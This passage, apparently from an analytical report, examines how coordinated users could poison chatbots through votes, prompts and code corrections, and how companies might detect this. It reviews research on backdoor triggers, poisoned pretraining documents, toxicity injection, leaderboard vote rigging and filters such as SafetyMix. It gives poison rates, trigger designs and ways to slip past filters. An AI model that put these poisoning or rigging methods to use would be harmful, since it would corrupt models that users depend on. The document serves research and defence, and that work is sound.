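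Part of the gap may come from how the researchers trained the models. For the open-ended tests, they made each training step a fifth as large and went through the data three times instead of once, because the model could otherwise collapse. The two kinds of test therefore used differently trained models. But the 93% result in the experiment with full control shows that a false fact can appear in open-ended answers if the training examples look like the questions people later ask.

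The DPO results were weaker still. Hillel and colleagues report 11% for two-choice questions but don't make clear whether this is the rate itself or the increase over the original model. Either way, it is far below the 51% and 65% they achieved with KTO, so it is hard to see why they call the effects comparable. The false claim also appeared in 5% of open-ended answers.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap in DPO training when 10% of the pairs were poisoned. The attack was meant to make models express negative views of AI. Two models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their responses to new prompts. This may be because, as the formula suggests, DPO rewards a difference between two answers and doesn't directly raise the probability of either.

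DPO can still be poisoned, however. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports a success rate of about 80% on one task with a small model that answers questions about images. On two of its three tasks, a strong effect appeared by the second pass through the data and remained through the fifth. The attack poisoned 8% of the training data. These attacks change the preference data directly, so they show how vulnerable DPO is to bad data, but not how easily an ordinary user could supply it.

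Hillel and colleagues used likes and dislikes as the only signal in their experiments and did not test a commercial training process. OpenAI and Meta combined users' reactions with other rewards. A second reward for accuracy might have counteracted the false claim about wags, if the reward model identified it as false. The researchers say they contacted the major providers about the attack. As of early October 2026, no replication or rebuttal appears to have been published.

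Their evidence is strongest for attacks that make an existing habit more common, such as writing insecure code. For new facts, they have shown that votes can change which of two statements a model prefers, but they have only weak evidence that another user would ever see the false one. A company that uses its chatbot to rank or compare products might still worry about such a preference, since those tasks resemble a two-choice question. *AI Integrity* (2026), which discusses hidden manipulation of AI systems, lists user feedback as a route that requires no access to a lab's internal systems. This describes the risk reasonably but adds no evidence of how well the attack works.

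### Attacking through prompts without any votes

In many training processes, users supply only the prompts, and a reward model scores the chatbot's new answers without any votes. OpenAI used customers' prompts in this way to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. An attacker can still choose subjects on which the reward model makes mistakes, despite controlling neither the answers nor the scores.

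In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model more toxic whenever a particular word appeared. For example, the chatbot might become abusive when someone mentioned "wag" and behave normally otherwise. The researchers looked for prompts that contained the word and led to toxic answers that still earned a high reward. Reinforcement learning on those prompts would then make such answers more likely.

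They found some prompts by searching existing texts, using the old model GPT-2 and a substitute reward model to predict what would happen. They optimized others by computer so that the model would repeat a toxic sentence contained in the prompt. Neither method required knowledge of the target model or its reward model.

The researchers tested Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on toxic comments from Wikipedia, with and without the chosen word. Another program scored the toxicity of its replies from 0 to 1. When 1% of the training prompts (roughly 40 of about 4,000) were poisoned ones from the optimized set, the average score was 0.254 with the word and 0.078 without it.

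Poisoned shares above 1% had smaller effects. At 5%, the scores were 0.179 with the word and 0.131 without it, and at 50% they were 0.217 and 0.139. Adding more poison should make an attack stronger, or at least no weaker. Chen and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, and chance may explain much of the striking result at 1%.

In one of their experiments with smaller models, the attack seems to have stopped training from removing a bad habit, without creating a new one. A 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.260 on prompts with the chosen word before any of this training. It scored 0.056 after training on clean prompts from everyday dialogues, and 0.252 after training that included the optimized prompts. Results varied between models. In a much smaller model, the score was 0.173 with prompts from the search method, below the 0.222 after clean training.

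The reward models in these experiments only classified text as toxic or as positive in tone. A better one would recognize more abusive answers and give them low scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that more capable chatbots might refuse many of the prompts, which would make a large attack difficult. Results from a few older models do not support the broad claim in their abstract that a hidden compromise is "potentially inevitable" wherever companies train on users' prompts.

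The estimate that 2 to 10 users could supply 1% of the prompts assumes a training set of only 4,000 to 20,000 prompts. Still, the method shows that a company can't rule out feedback poisoning just by ignoring thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. If it trains on users' prompts, those users can still influence which of the reward model's mistakes the chatbot learns from.

### When users can rewrite the answer

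Users of coding assistants often correct a suggestion before they use it. If the company trains on the corrected code, an attacker can write part of the training text directly, without having to get the model to produce it. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of attack in *FDI* and call it feedback data injection.

Researchers built a local coding assistant from an open-source program and a model with 350 million parameters. To imitate users' feedback, they divided a large collection of public Python code into five batches and trained the model on each in turn. In the last batch, they planted examples in which a particular line of code led to a completion of the attacker's choice. The completions they tested were an outdated security protocol, an advertisement for a software library, and an instruction to install a package with a misleading name.

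With nine poisoned examples among 85,082, Sun's attacker made the model produce the planted completion in 20.5% to 68.6% of tests, depending on the completion. With 0.1% of the batch poisoned, the success rate was at least 94% for all three completions. Without poisoned examples, the completions never appeared. Hillel's attack needed far more examples, which fits the fact that Hillel's attacker could only vote for a completion, while Sun's could write it. But the models and tests were also very different, and linking one fixed line of code to another is probably easier than changing a model's general knowledge.

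Sun and colleagues also showed that corrections can affect other users without any training. They used GPT-3.5 to re-create Jigsaw, a coding assistant that stores users' corrections and adds similar ones to the context of later requests. The system accepted 88 of 94 malicious corrections. These led to the unwanted output in 0.6% to 8.8% of requests from simulated users, depending on the instruction in the correction and the search method.

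Cursor's published accounts of Tab and Composer describe rewards for the model's own actions and don't mention training on code that users have rewritten. An attacker there would be more like Hillel's, since they could accept or reject a suggestion only after the model made it.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether later honest feedback would remove a planted completion. They poisoned only the first batch and then trained the model on four clean batches. The table shows how often the planted advertisement still appeared.

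| Poisoned share of first batch | After poisoned batch | After 1 clean batch | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 90.8% | 41.0% | 1.3% | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 100.0% | 98.9% | 84.0% | 57.8% | 31.0% |

At the lowest dose, the advertisement disappeared after one round of clean training. At the highest dose, it still appeared in almost a third of tests after four rounds, and the other two completions still appeared in more than 90%. When the researchers also poisoned the fifth batch, the advertisement appeared again in 18.8%, 94.9% and 99.0% of tests for the three doses. An attacker with few examples would therefore have to keep supplying them, and could tell when more were needed by asking the assistant for code after each update.

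Hillel and colleagues describe the changes to their models as durable, but they don't report testing whether those changes survive later rounds of clean feedback. If a company updates its chatbot every few weeks, a false claim about wags might fade after the next update, or it might last for years because nobody else votes on the subject.

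## How many coordinated users does it take?

The number depends mostly on how much honest feedback the company collects on the same subject. A hundred votes might be enough to change what a model says about an animal nobody else mentions, but even thousands might not make it rude to everyone. No one appears to have published a measurement on a commercial chatbot with real voters, so the numbers come from simulations, theory and experiments on related systems.

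An attack may require a fixed number of malicious votes or a fixed share of all votes. Hillel and colleagues favor the fixed number, since their attack lost little strength when they added far more ordinary feedback. On this view, a model needs a certain number of examples to learn something, however much unrelated data surrounds them. The other view is that honest examples dilute the malicious ones, so attacking a service with ten times as many voters takes ten times as many attackers. For a service that collects a million votes, this could be the difference between 100 malicious votes and 10,000.

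### Votes in general and votes on one subject

Suppose a chatbot writes 10 million messages a day and honest users rate 0.1% of them, about the rate at which Meta's users gave hearts. That makes 10,000 honest votes. A group with 1,000 accounts, each casting ten votes, would match that total and supply half of the day's votes. If one message in 10,000 is about wags, honest users cast about one vote a day on that subject. A group that casts all its votes there supplies 99.99% of them.

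Now suppose the service is 100 times larger. Honest users cast a million votes a day, and the group's share of all votes falls to about 1%. But only about 100 of the honest votes are about wags, so the group still casts 99% of the votes on that subject. Ten people casting ten votes each would be enough to match the number of honest votes about wags.

A coordinated group's share of the votes on a subject matters much more than its share of all votes, which is a poor guide to its influence. The group also needs a minimum number of votes, because a model may learn nothing from five examples even if nobody contradicts them.

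This calculation favors the group because it assumes that the company trains on every vote, that the chatbot writes the false answer often enough for people to reward it, and that votes are the only training signal. The group has less power if the company uses the votes to train a reward model and adds that model's score to other rewards.

Say that after the campaign this reward model gives the false answer 0.9 and the true answer 0.1, while a separate reward for accuracy gives them 0.3 and 0.8. If *w* is the weight on the votes, the true answer leads by

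(0.8 − 0.3) + *w*(0.1 − 0.9) = 0.5 − 0.8*w*.

At a weight of 0.3, the highest in Meta's experiment, the true answer still leads by 0.26, so training keeps favoring it. The false answer wins only if the weight exceeds 0.625. Recruiting more accounts would hardly help, because the vote-based score is already close to its maximum of 1.

But if the accuracy reward scores the two answers equally, the first term is zero and the false answer wins at any positive weight. Other rewards are therefore a good defense against a false claim about the capital of France, but perhaps not against one about a new restaurant.

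### Poisoned documents in pretraining

The most extensive evidence on how many poisoned samples an attack needs comes from pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In half of the runs, they used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

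The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. Each document began with an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to install the backdoor, but 250 were enough in models of every size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the backdoor was about equally effective in both.

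Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers turn a model into an assistant. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how often the trigger worked, whether the researchers mixed them with 1,000 or 100,000 harmless ones.

Votes could easily work differently, since voters can't write the text that the model learns. The trigger was also so rare that nothing in the clean data contradicted what the model learned about it, but a group that promotes one hotel over another will face contrary feedback from honest guests.

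The backdoors may not last either. In a related experiment, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that commercial models receive before release.

They also found that a model needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same training batch, perhaps because it has to learn the behavior over several separate updates. If this applies to votes, 1,000 votes in a single batch would have less effect than the same votes spread over several batches.

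### Chatbots that learn from their own conversations

In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) studied a situation closer to live feedback. They retrained two small chatbots on conversations the chatbots had just held. One was a 140-million-parameter model based on BART, an older language model, and the other was an early 400-million-parameter BlenderBot. For each, the researchers generated 24,000 conversations, with other chatbots playing the ordinary users, and then trained the chatbot to imitate what its users had written.

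In up to 40% of the conversations, an automated attacker posed as a user and wrote abusive messages. In the most elaborate version, the attacker was a chatbot trained on toxic Reddit comments. The table shows how often the retrained chatbots gave toxic replies to polite and to abusive messages.

| Poisoned share of conversations | BART, polite messages | BART, abusive messages | BlenderBot, polite messages | BlenderBot, abusive messages |
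|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 24.4% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 40.1% |
| 40% | 35.4% | 66.5% | 8.7% | 42.9% |

One percent of 24,000 conversations is 240, close to the 250 documents that were enough in pretraining, but these 240 had almost no effect on replies to polite messages. The ordinary conversations contained thousands of polite replies to polite messages, which directly counteracted the attack. They probably contained very few replies to abuse, so they counteracted the attack much less there. Because the size of the dataset was fixed, the experiment alone can't separate the effect of the attacker's share of the data from the effect of the number of attack conversations, but the difference between the two kinds of message fits the wag calculation.

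The researchers also tried to make the chatbots abusive only when a message contained a particular word. With 10% of conversations poisoned, the BART chatbot gave toxic replies to 74.8% of messages with the word and to 1.3% of clean messages without it. BlenderBot gave toxic replies to only 6.5% of messages with the word, perhaps because Meta had trained it on conversations chosen for qualities such as empathy. BlenderBot's rate rose to 70.6% when the attacker used more repetitive insults, but a company could spot those more easily.

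These percentages refer to conversations, and Weeks and colleagues did not model how many users it would take to produce them. If each attacker held ten times as many conversations as an ordinary user, about 1.1% of users could produce 10% of the conversations.

The researchers tested several defenses, all of which depended on software that recognizes toxic language. With 30% of conversations poisoned, removing toxic messages before training cut the BART chatbot's toxic replies to abuse from 60.5% to 5.9%. When the attacker replaced words with synonyms to evade such software, the rate rose to 36.7%. Adding a second filter on the chatbot's answers lowered it to 18.2%. These defenses would not help against a polite falsehood such as the claim about wags.

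The attackers here also wrote the text that the models learned, and both models were tiny by current standards. A company that trains on votes should be harder to attack than these results suggest, at least if the attackers want to make its chatbot generally rude.

### A theory of collective action

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large a group must be to change what an algorithm learns. They had in mind gig workers who depend on platforms that rank and classify them. In their model, a platform learns from everyone's data how to label items, such as tagging résumés with skills. The members of a group all add the same signal to their items, such as an unusual formatting mark, and give those items the label the group wants. The group succeeds if the platform then assigns that label to any item with the signal, no matter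 whose it is.

Three quantities determine the result:

- α is the group's share of the population.
- ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the share of ordinary data that already carries the signal. A distinctive signal has a small ξ.
- Δ measures how strongly the ordinary data with the signal favors some other label. It is at most 1.

If the platform always chooses the most common label for the data it sees, the group's success rate *S* is at least

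*S* ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × Δ × ξ.

Ordinary users' examples that carry the signal make up a fraction (1 − α)ξ of all data, and the group's examples make up α. If α is much larger than (1 − α)ξ, the group's label is the most common one almost everywhere the signal appears.

When Δ is at its maximum of 1, a group that makes up 1% of the population and uses a signal found in 0.1% of ordinary data succeeds at least 1 − 99 × 0.001 = 90.1% of the time. If the signal appears in 1% of ordinary data, the guarantee drops to a useless 1%, though the group might do better. To guarantee 90%, the group would have to make up about 9% of the population. In general, a 90% guarantee requires the group to produce ten times as much data with the signal as everyone else does.

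For a chatbot, the signal can be the subject of the conversation. The word "wag" hardly appears in honest conversations, so ξ is close to zero and a tiny group can dominate. Questions about Paris hotels are common, so a group would need many more members to have the same effect. If ξ were exactly zero, a group of any size would succeed completely under the formula. That holds only for an ideal learner with unlimited data, and a real model needs some minimum number of examples.

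Hardt and colleagues tested the theory by training a small language model more than 2,000 times on résumés from a platform for freelancers. The imagined group inserted an unusual dash every 20 words and changed the skill label. The group controlled the model's output by altering well under 0.5% of the training data, fewer than 125 of 25,000 résumés.

When the group could change only the text and not the label, it had to modify about 10% of the résumés that already had the desired label, or between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset, depending on the skill. Even then, it could reliably add the skill to the model's list of predictions but not make it the top one. Chatbot users are somewhere between the two cases, because their votes work somewhat like labels but they don't write the answers.

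The theory also helps explain why such groups may be rare. Suppose each member loses *c* by joining, and people who stay out still enjoy a fraction γ of the benefit. A selfish person gains by joining only if *S* is greater than *c*/(1 − γ). If *c* is 0.1 and γ is 0.8, the campaign must already be succeeding half the time before that person would join. A change to a chatbot's weights reaches everyone, so γ is close to 1 and a selfish person almost never gains by joining. Volunteers need another motive, such as anger, amusement or conviction. A company with 1,000 fake accounts doesn't have this problem, because it bears all the costs and keeps the profit.

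Groups can also interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) describes experiments with text classification and recommendations in which one group's success rate fell from almost 100% on its own to nearly 25% when a second group was active. In other cases, one group unintentionally helped the other. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several groups and derives bounds that each group can calculate while knowing only part of what the others are doing. So far the framework covers classification, but not chatbots that write free text.

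Rival campaigns would therefore offer some protection on contested subjects such as elections, but a group may face no opposition on a subject that only it cares about. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), which improves on some of Hardt's bounds, concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to collective action.

### Sincere users who exaggerate

People can distort the feedback without fake accounts or false beliefs. Suppose 100 users rate how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the company uses the average. Eighty want a 4 and twenty want a 7, so honest answers give 4.6. If the twenty all say 10, the average rises to 5.2, closer to the 7 they want. The other eighty can bring it back to the 4 they want by saying 2.5, but then nobody's rating reflects what they think.

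Someone using a thumbs button can exaggerate by voting down an acceptable answer in the hope of getting a better one. Economists call a system *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this idea to the people whose judgements train a model. Training is strategyproof if nobody can expect to get a model that suits them better by reporting dishonestly, whatever data the others supply. A weaker version allows a small gain, ε, from misreporting.

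In the example, one person who says 10 instead of 7 moves the average by only 0.03. With a million users the gain would be negligible, so a large service is nearly strategyproof for individuals. But if the same 20% of users exaggerate together, they move the average by 0.6 however large the service is. The definition covers only one person changing their report at a time, so it doesn't rule out manipulation by a coordinated group.

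A company could use the median instead of the average. In the example, the median is 4 whether or not the minority exaggerates. But the median doesn't reflect how many people disagree or by how much. If 51 people wanted a 4 and 49 wanted a 7, it would still be 4. Preferences about a chatbot also have many dimensions, so votes on something like a poem have no obvious median.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that the people giving feedback represent the population the model should serve. That assumption is doubtful for live votes because users choose whether to vote. An organized minority could gain influence by voting more often than everyone else, even if all its votes were sincere.

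### Rigging a chatbot leaderboard

The nearest measurements of coordinated voting come from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings, using a formula in which the probability that model *a* beats model *b* is

1 / (1 + 10^((*r*_b − *r*_a)/400)),

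where *r*_a and *r*_b are their ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time.

A company that wants to promote its own model must first recognize the model's answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that a program that only counted the words in an answer could identify most models with over 95% accuracy if the attacker chose a suitable prompt. In attacks simulated using past votes, moving a model between places in the top five took between 163 and 3,756 false votes.

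Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, needed 3,127 more votes to climb from fifth place to first, about 7% of the 47,703 it already had. But the site chooses the models at random, so the attacker had to enter about 206,000 prompts to get Claude often enough. With 1,000 accounts each entering ten prompts a day, this would take about three weeks.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for an attacker to use nearly every vote. All the ratings depend on each other, so an attacker can help a model without voting on it. For instance, if the model has often beaten a certain rival, false votes for that rival make the model's earlier wins count for more.

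In a simulation based on about 1.7 million real votes, 20,000 false votes raised a model by about ten places on average when the attacker also voted on matchups between other models, and by about four when the attacker voted only on matchups that included it. In some cases a few hundred votes were enough to improve a model's rank. Adding up to 100,000 honest votes during the attack, five times the number of false ones, reduced the gain by only about one place. The honest votes were spread across many pairs of models and mostly confirmed the existing order, while all the false votes were meant to raise one model.

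This agrees with the reasoning about wags, but a leaderboard is in some respects easier to manipulate than a chatbot. Where models have nearly equal ratings, a tiny change in score can move one past several others, and the attacker can check the result in the public ranking. In the test with 100,000 honest votes, the model started around 92nd place, so its gain of eight to ten places was much less valuable than a similar climb near the top.

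Both studies simulated the coordinated users. When *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* appeared, the operators of Chatbot Arena said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. They already used measures such as vote limits and bot protection, and were adding logins.

### When is coordination an attack?

The same mathematics applies to fraudsters and trade unions, but researchers describe coordinated groups in very different terms. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* compares one to a cartel. Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", because people are pursuing legitimate interests that differ from the company's. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) places this work in a tradition of *data leverage*, in which people use their data to put pressure on a company, for example by withholding it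 in a data strike or changing it together.

Some of these campaigns don't require anyone to lie. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes that music listeners coordinate changes to their playlists to influence what a streaming service recommends, and contrasts this authentic use of the service with artificial attacks. *Performative Prediction* (2023) mentions similar strategies to win more exposure for underrepresented artists and to raise prices on ride-hailing platforms.

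Coordination alone is a poor reason to call something an attack. If a patients' association asks its members to vote down answers that recommend an outdated treatment, each member casts a sincere vote from a single account, and the company learns something that most users could not have told it. If a drug manufacturer casts the same votes through 1,000 fake accounts, it deceives the company about how many people hold that view, even if the view is correct. To tell the two cases apart, the company would need to know something about the people behind the votes.

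Deliberately false data is harder to defend as representation, but people may still intend it as protest. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement to feed future AI models misleading or corrupted material until they become too unreliable to use. TechRadar calls this both an act of protest and a real security concern, and warns of collateral damage.

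Opponents of AI companies could do less harm with a data strike, which deprives a company of training data without putting anything false into its chatbot's answers. The movement's goal of making a chatbot unreliable in general is also difficult, because it would have to compete with honest data on almost every subject. In Weeks's experiment, poisoning 1% of conversations hardly changed the replies to ordinary messages. The movement would be more likely to succeed on subjects with little other data, such as a rare disease or a small town, but people asking about those subjects would also have few other places to check the answers.

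## Can coordinated feedback be detected and discounted?

Companies can detect some coordinated feedback. In an experiment at Meta, a filter removed most of the damage done by users who often gave false feedback. The same filter made things worse when hostile users all gave the same kind of false feedback and honest users had given few examples to contradict it. A coordinated group that picks an obscure subject creates much the same situation.

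A company can intervene when people open accounts and vote, when it selects training examples, when it trains the model, and when it releases a new checkpoint.

### Limits on accounts and votes

A company can limit how many votes it counts from each account. Hillel's main experiments used 200 poisoned examples, which a single user could produce. If a company counted only one vote per account on any subject, the same attack would need 200 accounts. This helps only if accounts are expensive or hard to get, for instance because each needs its own phone number. At a dollar per account, the attack would cost $200, which might deter a prankster but would be unlikely to deter a business such as a hotel chain.

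The company can also take the majority or median vote, so that a few extreme votes have little influence. This works only while most voters are honest. If ten honest users vote that wags don't exist, eleven fake accounts can outvote them, no matter how many other honest users the service has who didn't vote on the question.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes an experiment in which hospitals trained a shared medical model by sending in updates instead of patients' records. Three rules designed to resist bad updates failed when fake participants made up 50% or 60% of the total. A fourth method, FoolsGold, looked for participants whose updates were suspiciously alike. When the fake participants all sent identical updates, FoolsGold ignored them completely, and the model stayed accurate even when they were the majority.

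But when each fake participant added some random variation, the fakes became less alike than the honest hospitals, whose updates were similar because they reflected the same medical facts. A rule that penalizes similarity would then count against the honest participants. The same could happen with votes, since honest people who recognize a mistake will also tend to vote alike.

Fake accounts may have something else in common, such as the source of their money. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) used this clue in an open rating system for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for people. The researchers grouped reviewers whose accounts had shared funding and removed the ratings they flagged as fake. The main effect was to leave many agents with no ratings. A chatbot company that discarded suspect feedback might also have none left on an obscure subject. That would be fairly safe,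 because the model would keep its previous answer.

### Monitoring for bursts and shifts

The timing of feedback may also expose a campaign. Zhang and colleagues propose that companies record how fast each account submits feedback and compare the pattern of ratings with an earlier baseline. They would treat a sudden 400% rise in five-star ratings for one tool from a single region as a warning sign, along with votes that arrive at fixed intervals. They also suggest checking whether less safe answers are earning higher rewards and whether one customer supplies most of the bad reports about a tool.

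Zhang and colleagues propose these methods but report no test of how many campaigns they would catch. The methods would work best against an attacker who is in a hurry or uses simple software. A patient group whose members vote from different places at irregular times would leave fewer traces. A subject like wags may have no baseline, so even a few votes would look unusual, but so would the first honest question about a newly discovered animal.

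False alarms are a practical problem too. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 subjects and flags one whenever it gets more votes in a day than chance would produce once in 1,000 days. Chance alone would cause about 100 alarms a day. News events would cause many more, because thousands of people may suddenly ask about the same subject and give similar feedback. Staff can use the alarms to decide where to look, but they still have to find out whether the votes are honest.

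### SafetyMix: judging feedback by its author

Meta wanted BlenderBot 3 to learn from the public, and Shuster and colleagues wrote that this required training methods that could withstand hostile users. Meta's researchers tested several such methods in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022). They built a benchmark, SafetyMix, in which simulated users supply short messages and label each one "safe" or "unsafe". A small language model then learns from these labels to classify new messages.

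The messages came from paid workers, so the researchers knew the correct labels. Some messages were ordinary, and others were deliberately difficult, such as abuse without swear words. Each experiment used only 200 messages, about ten per user. In most experiments, half the users were "helpers", who labeled everything correctly, and the rest were "trolls" of one type.

Ju and colleagues began by looking for labels that the rest of the data contradicted. They divided the messages into several parts, trained a model on all parts but one, and had it predict the labels in the part they had left out. They repeated this until they had a prediction for every message. A label that disagreed with the prediction was suspicious, and they used this in four ways:

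- **Single examples:** remove every suspicious example.
- **Whole users:** remove everything from users with too many suspicious examples.
- **Users and examples:** remove the worst users, then the suspicious examples from everyone else.
- **Combined score:** score each example together with its author's other examples, and remove those that score too low.

The combined score for an example *x* is

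score(*x*) = α *f*(*x*) + (1 − α) *g*(the same user's other examples),

where *f*(*x*) = *yp* + (1 − *y*)(1 − *p*). Here *y* is the user's label, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and *p* is the model's predicted probability that the message is unsafe. The value *f* is therefore the probability the model gives to the user's label. The second part, *g*, is the average of *f* over the user's other examples, and α sets how much the example itself counts.

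Say two users label the same borderline message as safe, and the model estimates a 40% chance that it is unsafe. Then *f* is 0.6 for both labels. If α is 0.5, the score is 0.75 for a user whose other labels average 0.9, and 0.4 for a user whose other labels average 0.2. With a cutoff of 0.5, the filter would keep the first user's label and discard the second user's.

The table shows error rates on new messages, with safe and unsafe messages counting equally. "Perfect removal" means the researchers used the correct labels to remove exactly the bad examples.

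| Other half of the users | No filter | Single examples | Whole users | Users and examples | Combined score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More helpers | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Trolls: reverse 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master trolls: the same, with difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls: label at random 80% of the time | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
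| Safe trolls: label everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls: label everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight trolls: submit only difficult unsafe messages, labeled safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, removing both users and examples cut the error rate from 31% to 12%. Removing whole users worked less well than removing individual examples, partly because these trolls label a fifth of their messages correctly and the training set was too small to lose good data.

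Even the best filter removed many correct examples. It found 83% of the ordinary trolls' bad examples, but only 54% of what it removed was bad. In a set of 200 examples, about 80 of them with wrong labels, it would remove roughly 66 wrong labels and 57 correct ones. About 14 of the remaining 77 examples would have wrong labels, so the share of wrong labels would fall from 40% to about 18%. A company with millions of votes could discard half its good data and still have plenty, but the loss matters in an experiment this small.

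### Why gaslight trolls defeated the filters

Gaslight trolls submit abuse that is hard to recognize and always label it safe. When half the users did this, no filter did better than ordinary training, and removing users and examples raised the error rate from 21% to 28%.

The likely reason is that the filter learned what was normal from the same data it was supposed to clean. Only about 10% of the original messages were unsafe, so among 200 examples, the helpers may have contributed about ten unsafe messages with correct labels. The trolls contributed about 100 unsafe messages labeled safe. A model trained on this data learns that such messages are usually safe, so the trolls' labels match its predictions and the helpers' few "unsafe" labels look suspicious. Removing those labels takes away many of the examples the classifier needs to recognize abuse. Ju and colleagues also point to the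 imbalance, and note that the data contained no correctly labeled examples of this difficult kind.

This explanation fits the results of the filter for single examples well, since that filter found only 12% of the gaslight trolls' examples and 71% of what it removed was good. It fits the results of the filter for whole users badly, because that filter had the highest error rate, 38%, even though it found 63% of the trolls' examples and removed no good ones. The researchers do not explain this result.

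A group that promotes wags would be in a similar position to the gaslight trolls. If its members supply almost all the examples on the subject, a filter trained on those examples will treat the false answer as normal and an honest objection as the outlier. The filter also needs other examples from the same account to calculate *g*, and a fake account that votes only once provides none.

### What Meta found in real conversations

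Ju and colleagues then tried the approach on messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the messages to be poor because they were off topic, nonsensical, rude or otherwise bad. Of these, 42% were rude or inappropriate, which is about 13% of all messages.

For the test, three crowdworkers judged each of 527 messages from 81 conversations, and the researchers used the majority judgment. They replaced the trust score with the output of an existing safety classifier because the users had not labeled their own messages. Scoring messages together with others from the same user identified bad messages better than scoring each one alone. This supports the idea that people who behave badly once tend to do so again. But the test measured detection of bad messages, so it doesn't show how well the method would detect false votes.

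The researchers also did not study repeated rounds of training. A filtering mistake in one round can influence the model that helps filter the next, so errors might grow or be corrected over time. The researchers suggest that trusted users could help police the others, much as Wikipedia's editors deal with vandalism.

### Honest users who look like trolls

When everyone in SafetyMix was honest, most of the filters still raised the error rate, from 4% to 5% or 6%, because they misclassified some helpers as trolls. An increase of one or two points may be acceptable in return for protection, but the misclassified helpers are mainly people whose honest labels differ from the model's predictions.

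Suppose a word is an insult to most people but a friendly greeting in one community. Members of that community mark messages as safe when they contain it. The model has learned mostly from everyone else and gives the word a 90% probability of being unsafe, so each of these labels gets a trust score of 0.1. A filter that removes single examples would discard the community's view of the word, and one that removes whole users might also discard those members' feedback on unrelated topics such as recipes and train times.

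The company might not notice that the filter makes the model less accurate for the community. If the community makes up 2% of users and the model's error rate for them rises from 10% to 50%, the overall error rate rises by 0.8 percentage points. Staff who check only the average may conclude that the filter is working well.

Coordination makes this harder. The patients' association that asks its members to vote down an outdated treatment would produce a burst of similar votes on a subject with little other feedback, which a monitoring system should flag. An automatic filter would delete these votes, but a staff member who reads them may discover that they are right. A company that wants to learn from minorities therefore needs to review some of the feedback its filters reject.

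### Learning only from claims that pass a check

Filters like those in SafetyMix compare users with one another. A company could instead check whether the answer users want the model to learn is true. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) trained small language models, with between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on a stream of short factual claims and varied which checks a claim had to pass. The stream contained true facts and lies about invented people, whom the models could not have known, along with lies about real facts they did know.

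Some methods for updating a model select the claims to which it gives a low probability. This is a sensible way to find news, but lies about well-known facts also get a low probability. With only this rule, the main model learned 99% to 100% of the lies about known facts, compared with 89% for a control that selected claims at random.

Metales and Grabenheinrich then tried a check that compares each claim with the original model's own answer. For every claim *c*, they calculated

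gap(*c*) = *s*(*c*) − *s*(the model's own answer),

where *s* is the average surprise per token, the negative logarithm of its probability. They held back claims with a gap of 6 or more. Roughly speaking, each token of such a claim is at least 400 times less likely than a token of the model's own answer, because e⁶ is about 403.

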